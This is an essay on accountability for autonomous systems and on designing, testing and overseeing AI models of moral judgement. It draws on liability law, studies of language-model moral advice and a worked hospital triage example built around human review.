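In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been streaming a television show, so she was partly at fault. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and found its software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

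Many lawyers reply to Matthias that liability rules can close the responsibility gap, because the law can make someone pay without proof of fault. In Germany, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even if they did nothing wrong, and a software fault is normally no excuse. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. German law doubled the maximum compensation for injuries from automated driving to €10 million. Supervisors are liable only if they neglect their duties, which gives them some protection from being blamed for the system's failures.

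The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail, because software errors are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the car's data. A new EU directive should help, because it treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect when the technology is very complex. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

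This reply is convincing about compensation. It also shows that a responsibility gap is partly a choice, since a company that sells an unpredictable machine can agree to pay for harm it didn't foresee, as a dog's owner does. But paying is different from being to blame. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people who have lost a relative to a machine may want somebody to punish, and that if nobody deserves it, they may turn on a scapegoat.

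Paying compensation is also different from explaining a decision. German law requires a driverless car's keeper to store data about accidents, which could show that the car swerved and what its sensors detected. If the car swerved because its manufacturer had decided that it should save the greater number, the insurer could compensate the family of the person it hit but could not justify that decision to them. The manufacturer would have to justify it, and members of parliament would have to explain why they had left the decision to a manufacturer.

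## How should models of moral judgement be designed and used?

A model of moral judgement that is good enough for one use may be unfit for another. A hospital might use the same model to describe how the public would rank patients, to look for contradictions in its own admissions policy, to advise a doctor, or to decide who gets a bed. Uses later in this list need stronger evidence because more depends on the output and people have fewer chances to correct it.

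### Describing judgements

A model that describes moral judgement has to match what a particular population judges, including how much its members disagree. Correlation is a weak test of this. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard compared the predictions of two older OpenAI models with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings but were clearly wrong for 52 of the situations. For example, if people rate three acts −1, 0 and 2 and a model predicts −3, 0 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but the model overstates both their disapproval and their approval by a factor of three.

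Averages can also hide disagreement. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 choices between kidney patients, taken from an earlier study of people. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and each model answered each question 60 times. In the earlier study, 17% of people's answers went to the less popular patient in a pair, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' answers. A model that always picks the patient whom 83% of people favour is right about the majority, but its answers don't show that the other 17% disagree.

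Like people, the models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed more over dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer. They also combined features differently from people, who usually put age before drinking but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. On the easy pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' surveys, the models chose the same patient as nearly everyone, but on several of the controversial pairs, most models chose the patient most people had rejected.

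Newer models may do better, but a test of only easy cases would have missed the problem in these models. Anyone who presents a model as a description of moral judgement should show that it predicts the answers of new people from the population it is meant to describe, and should report results for easy and contested cases separately.

### Checking a policy

Suppose a hospital's policy says that age must not count, and also that beds go to the patients who would gain the most years of life. A program can reveal the conflict by generating pairs of imaginary patients who differ only in age, applying the second rule and showing that the ranking changes with age. Only the hospital can say what it meant. It might drop one of the clauses, or reply that it only meant to forbid counting age for its own sake.

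For this use, the people who wrote the policy have to confirm that the formal version means the same as the written one. The builders also have to show that the program finds contradictions. They could plant 50 contradictions in copies of the policy and count the correct and false alerts. If the program finds 45 and raises 15 false alarms, it catches 90% of the planted contradictions and a quarter of its alerts are wrong. A policy that passes the check can still be a bad one, because the program only tests for consistency.

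### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be?

A model that can both describe and recommend may give a description when the user asked for a recommendation, or the reverse. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) with 697 pairs of candidates who had identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and the other from a group that has faced discrimination. The pairs covered hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation, but not healthcare. Six models answered two questions about each pair: who is likely to be picked, and who should be picked?

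The researchers scored each model as follows:

separation = share of "should" answers that treat the two equally − share of "likely" answers that treat them equally

A model scores high if it predicts discrimination when asked what will happen and avoids it when asked what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 79% of its "should" answers and about 24% of its "likely" answers, so its average separation was 0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, because it nearly always predicted equal outcomes but often picked a candidate when the prompt told it to choose one. Without that instruction, it scored 0.02.

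These scores depend heavily on wording. In a simplified prompt, removing one word such as "should" or "likely" moved a model's average by up to 0.46. When the models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, all six also tended to pick the one listed first. The main test always listed the privileged candidate first, so this looked like favouritism towards privileged people until the researchers reversed the order. Averaged over both orders, all six leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate in hiring. A tool that compares patients two at a time should therefore run each pair in both orders. The score also doesn't show whether the predictions are true, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is a contested standard.

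*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) added a third question. In its 1,296 prompts, someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always answered that reporting was right. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was close to them. The models' answers about what they themselves would do followed their answers about what was right.

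The paper treats this as a worrying lack of social sensitivity. That seems hasty, because an adviser who recommends what is right over what is common hasn't made a mistake. The models would be mistaken if loyalty to a sibling were a good enough reason to stay silent, but predictions of what people do can't show whether it is.

### Taking a moral view on someone else's word

Most of us believe there are more than four states of matter because physicists say so. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a professor says so. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) collects philosophers' explanations for the difference. Alison Hills, for example, argues that people who defer on moral questions miss the chance to develop their own moral understanding. Others think deference is inauthentic, or that it deprives a community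 of its members' contributions.

David Enoch argued in 2014 that if I know you judge a certain kind of moral case better than I do, I should defer to you, because relying on my own judgement exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. This is convincing when there is little time and a mistake would harm other people. A doctor with five minutes to choose between two patients has good reason to follow a colleague who has handled many such cases well. Hills's argument is stronger for a doctor who will face similar choices for years and has time to learn the reasons. Enoch's argument also applies only when there are grounds for believing that the adviser has better judgement, and a language model's scores on tests of moral reasoning don't show that the values it reasons from are right.

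People can also learn from advice without deferring to it. A good argument is still good if it comes from an unreliable source, so a person can judge the reasons for themselves and ignore who offered them. Whether AI advice is harmful therefore depends partly on how it persuades people.

### How people respond to AI advice

People often think highly of moral advice from language models. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. The study measured how good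 the advice seemed, and fluent writing may explain part of the result, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about a similar experiment.

Advice can change people's judgements even when it is arbitrary. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, using slightly different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed these answers to people who were judging trolley problems. They recruited 1,851 Americans and analysed the responses of the 767 who could later correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was.

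Participants moved towards whichever advice they had read. In the case where someone pushes a stranger off a bridge, the advice changed the majority's view. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they claimed they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, likewise found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though it did not affect every kind of decision.

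Landes and colleagues tried to find out why people are persuaded. In one experiment, participants asked a chatbot for advice on other problems before getting its advice on a moral dilemma. For some participants, the researchers had made the earlier advice useless, such as telling a person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. These participants trusted the chatbot much less, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much as it influenced those who had seen a good chatbot.

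In another experiment, the chatbot recommended a selfish choice, such as breaking a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 because a stranger would pay $300. It gave plausible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation alone moved people about seven points towards the selfish choice on a 100-point scale, and adding plausible reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons moved people about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it.

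This may be slightly too pessimistic. The plausible reasons mostly explained that an extra $100 is useful, which participants already knew. A consideration that hadn't occurred to them might have influenced them more.

A developer who wants a model to advise people should have to show that its good arguments persuade them more than its bad ones. That takes an experiment in which people judge a case, read advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and judge again. Giving people an argument for each side may be a better safeguard than labelling the advice as AI-generated, which isn't enough. In Wolff's experiments, participants who saw conflicting advice from a human and an AI relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. Richter adds that a good friend or teacher sometimes resists our ideas, whereas a chatbot may just agree with them.

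### Should a machine make the decision?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the best-known case against delegating moral decisions to machines. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, lives depend on Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but it has no moral role because it only alerts the operator, who decides what to do.

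Most of the usual reasons for building moral machines look weak. If the aim is to prevent injuries, engineers can add safety features, as they do with lift doors, or restrict where a machine operates. If a machine is too complex to predict, that is also a reason not to trust it. Even if machines reasoned about morality better than people, relying on them could erode our moral skills, which are part of a good life. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

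Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argued in 2021 that it is more useful to ask what a particular kind of machine would do, and where, than to argue for or against all machines that make moral judgements. In some cases there is no time to consult a person, such as when a driverless car is half a second from a crash.

The distinction between situation and role is also less clear than it seems. Someone had to decide how strong a sign must be before Corti raises an alert, and that decision weighs missed heart attacks against false alarms. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes James Moor's distinction between machines that designers constrain to follow moral standards and machines that can justify their own actions. A kidney-matching program that breaks ties by patients' drinking habits belongs to the first, simpler kind. Each use of it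 settles a moral question, but a moratorium on machines that reason about ethics would not cover it because it does no moral reasoning.

Before a machine decides cases, its operator should be able to show that its values were chosen by people with the authority to choose them, and that it does better than current practice by the standard they chose. The people affected also need reasons for the decision and a way to appeal, as the law often requires. These conditions are easier to meet when the rules are settled and mistakes can be reversed. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. The experiments on advice suggest that oversight will achieve little if the human sees the machine's answer before forming a judgement.

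### Building a model that can abstain

One way to keep people involved is to have the model refer difficult cases to them. A simple rule compares two costs. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct by the agreed standard. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs c, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the model should refer the case when

p < 1 − c

If a referral is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the model refers every case where it is less than 90% confident. If a referral is three-tenths as bad, the threshold falls to 70%. Statisticians can check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but how bad a referral is compared with a mistake is a value judgement.

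A referral should also explain what made the case hard. Suppose a tool models each member of a 100-person panel separately. For one pair of patients, 55 members would choose A with 95% probability and 45 would choose A with only 5% probability. For another pair, every member would choose A with 54.5% probability. The average probability of choosing A is 54.5% for both pairs. In the first case the panel is firmly divided and someone has to settle the dispute, while in the second everyone is unsure, so more information or a coin toss might be enough. Some systems can't represent the first case. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from one ethicist's verdicts, and according to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed.

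Language models don't reliably abstain when a prompt allows it. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the pairs and the models hardly ever did. Other wordings, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. When a coin flip was one of the options, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

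The models couldn't predict which people would flip a coin because they had information about the two patients but not about the person judging them. Suppose 20% of people would flip a coin over a pair of patients, and a model also flips 20% of the time. Its rate is right, but 80% of its flips will be for people who made a choice. A more useful model would report that 20% of people would flip a coin, and a separate rule would determine when to refer a case. Dickerson and colleagues similarly recommend showing several plausible answers with their frequencies, logging every abstention for review, and stating whose values the model represents.

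### A triage tool from start to finish

A hospital expecting a bad winter might want software to help when more patients need intensive care than it has beds. It could decide at the start that the tool will advise triage officers and never assign a bed itself. The screen would separate the prediction, "chance of survival with a bed", from the recommendation, "priority under hospital policy", and show the recommendation with the name of the committee that approved the policy.

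Before anyone chooses features, the hospital asks people outside the software team to look for problems. The need for this became clear in England in March 2020, when the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told hospitals to use a frailty scale in decisions about critical care for COVID-19. Within days, after objections on behalf of disabled people, it said the scale should not be used for younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities, who can need daily help and still have a good chance of recovery.

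In the imaginary hospital, a lawyer raises the same point about a mobility score. A sociologist objects to counting earlier emergency visits, because people without a regular doctor make more of them. An anthropologist who has spent months on the wards reports that staff sometimes write "confused" about patients who speak little English. The team drops the mobility score and the count of emergency visits, and has interpreters help to assess confusion.

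The hospital's ethics committee then surveys 200 local residents about what should count. Residents see each pair of patients in both orders, can answer "treat them equally" or "I can't decide", and are asked for their reasons. Two weeks later, the same people answer again. The share who want to count dependents falls from 60% to 52%, and a quarter of respondents change their answer. The hospital publishes both percentages and the main reasons on each side. The committee considers them, makes its choices and keeps a record.

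| Question | Decision | Who decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should priority depend on? | How much a bed raises the chance of survival | Committee, unanimously | Beds should go where they make the most difference |
| Does age count? | Only if it affects survival | Committee, on legal advice | Patients of all ages have equal standing |
| Do dependents count? | No | Committee, by seven votes to four | Unfair to people without children; the minority's reasons are attached |
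| When are two patients too close to rank? | When they differ by less than 10 percentage points | Committee, on statisticians' advice | Predictions are often wrong by that much |
| How should officers break ties? | By lottery | Committee, by nine votes to two | Residents did not agree on a better method |

The team tests the tool on last winter's records before using it on patients. It swaps the order of patients, rewords their notes and compares results for different groups. In these tests, the tool refers 10% of fluent English speakers but 30% of other patients, whose referral rate is higher because their notes contain less information. If a referral takes 20 minutes, the average delay is two minutes for fluent speakers and six for the others. Lowering the threshold would hide the problem, so the hospital pays for better notes.

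Triage officers also practise on old cases, writing down their own ranking and reasons before they see the tool's. The team reverses some of the tool's recommendations to check whether the officers notice. Officers who accept most of the reversed recommendations get more training, and the tool stays out of use until they improve.

In January, two patients need the last bed. Carla has a 70% chance of surviving with it and a 40% chance without it. David has a 50% chance with it and a 15% chance without it. Carla is more likely to survive if she gets the bed, but it would raise David's chance by 35 percentage points and hers by 30. Under the committee's policy, David would come first, but the difference is only five points, so the tool refers the case.

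The officer checks both sets of notes, finds no reason to favor either patient and draws lots, which Carla wins. The officer tells David's family that the bed would have helped both patients about equally and that a lottery decided who got it. The family can ask a second officer to review the decision within the hour. That officer can correct an error in the notes but can't redraw the lots just because the family dislikes the result.

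In spring, the committee reviews how often officers overruled the tool, how many cases the tool referred and which appeals succeeded. It also surveys the residents again. The committee's approval of the tool expires at the end of May, and the hospital switches the tool off unless the committee votes to renew the approval.
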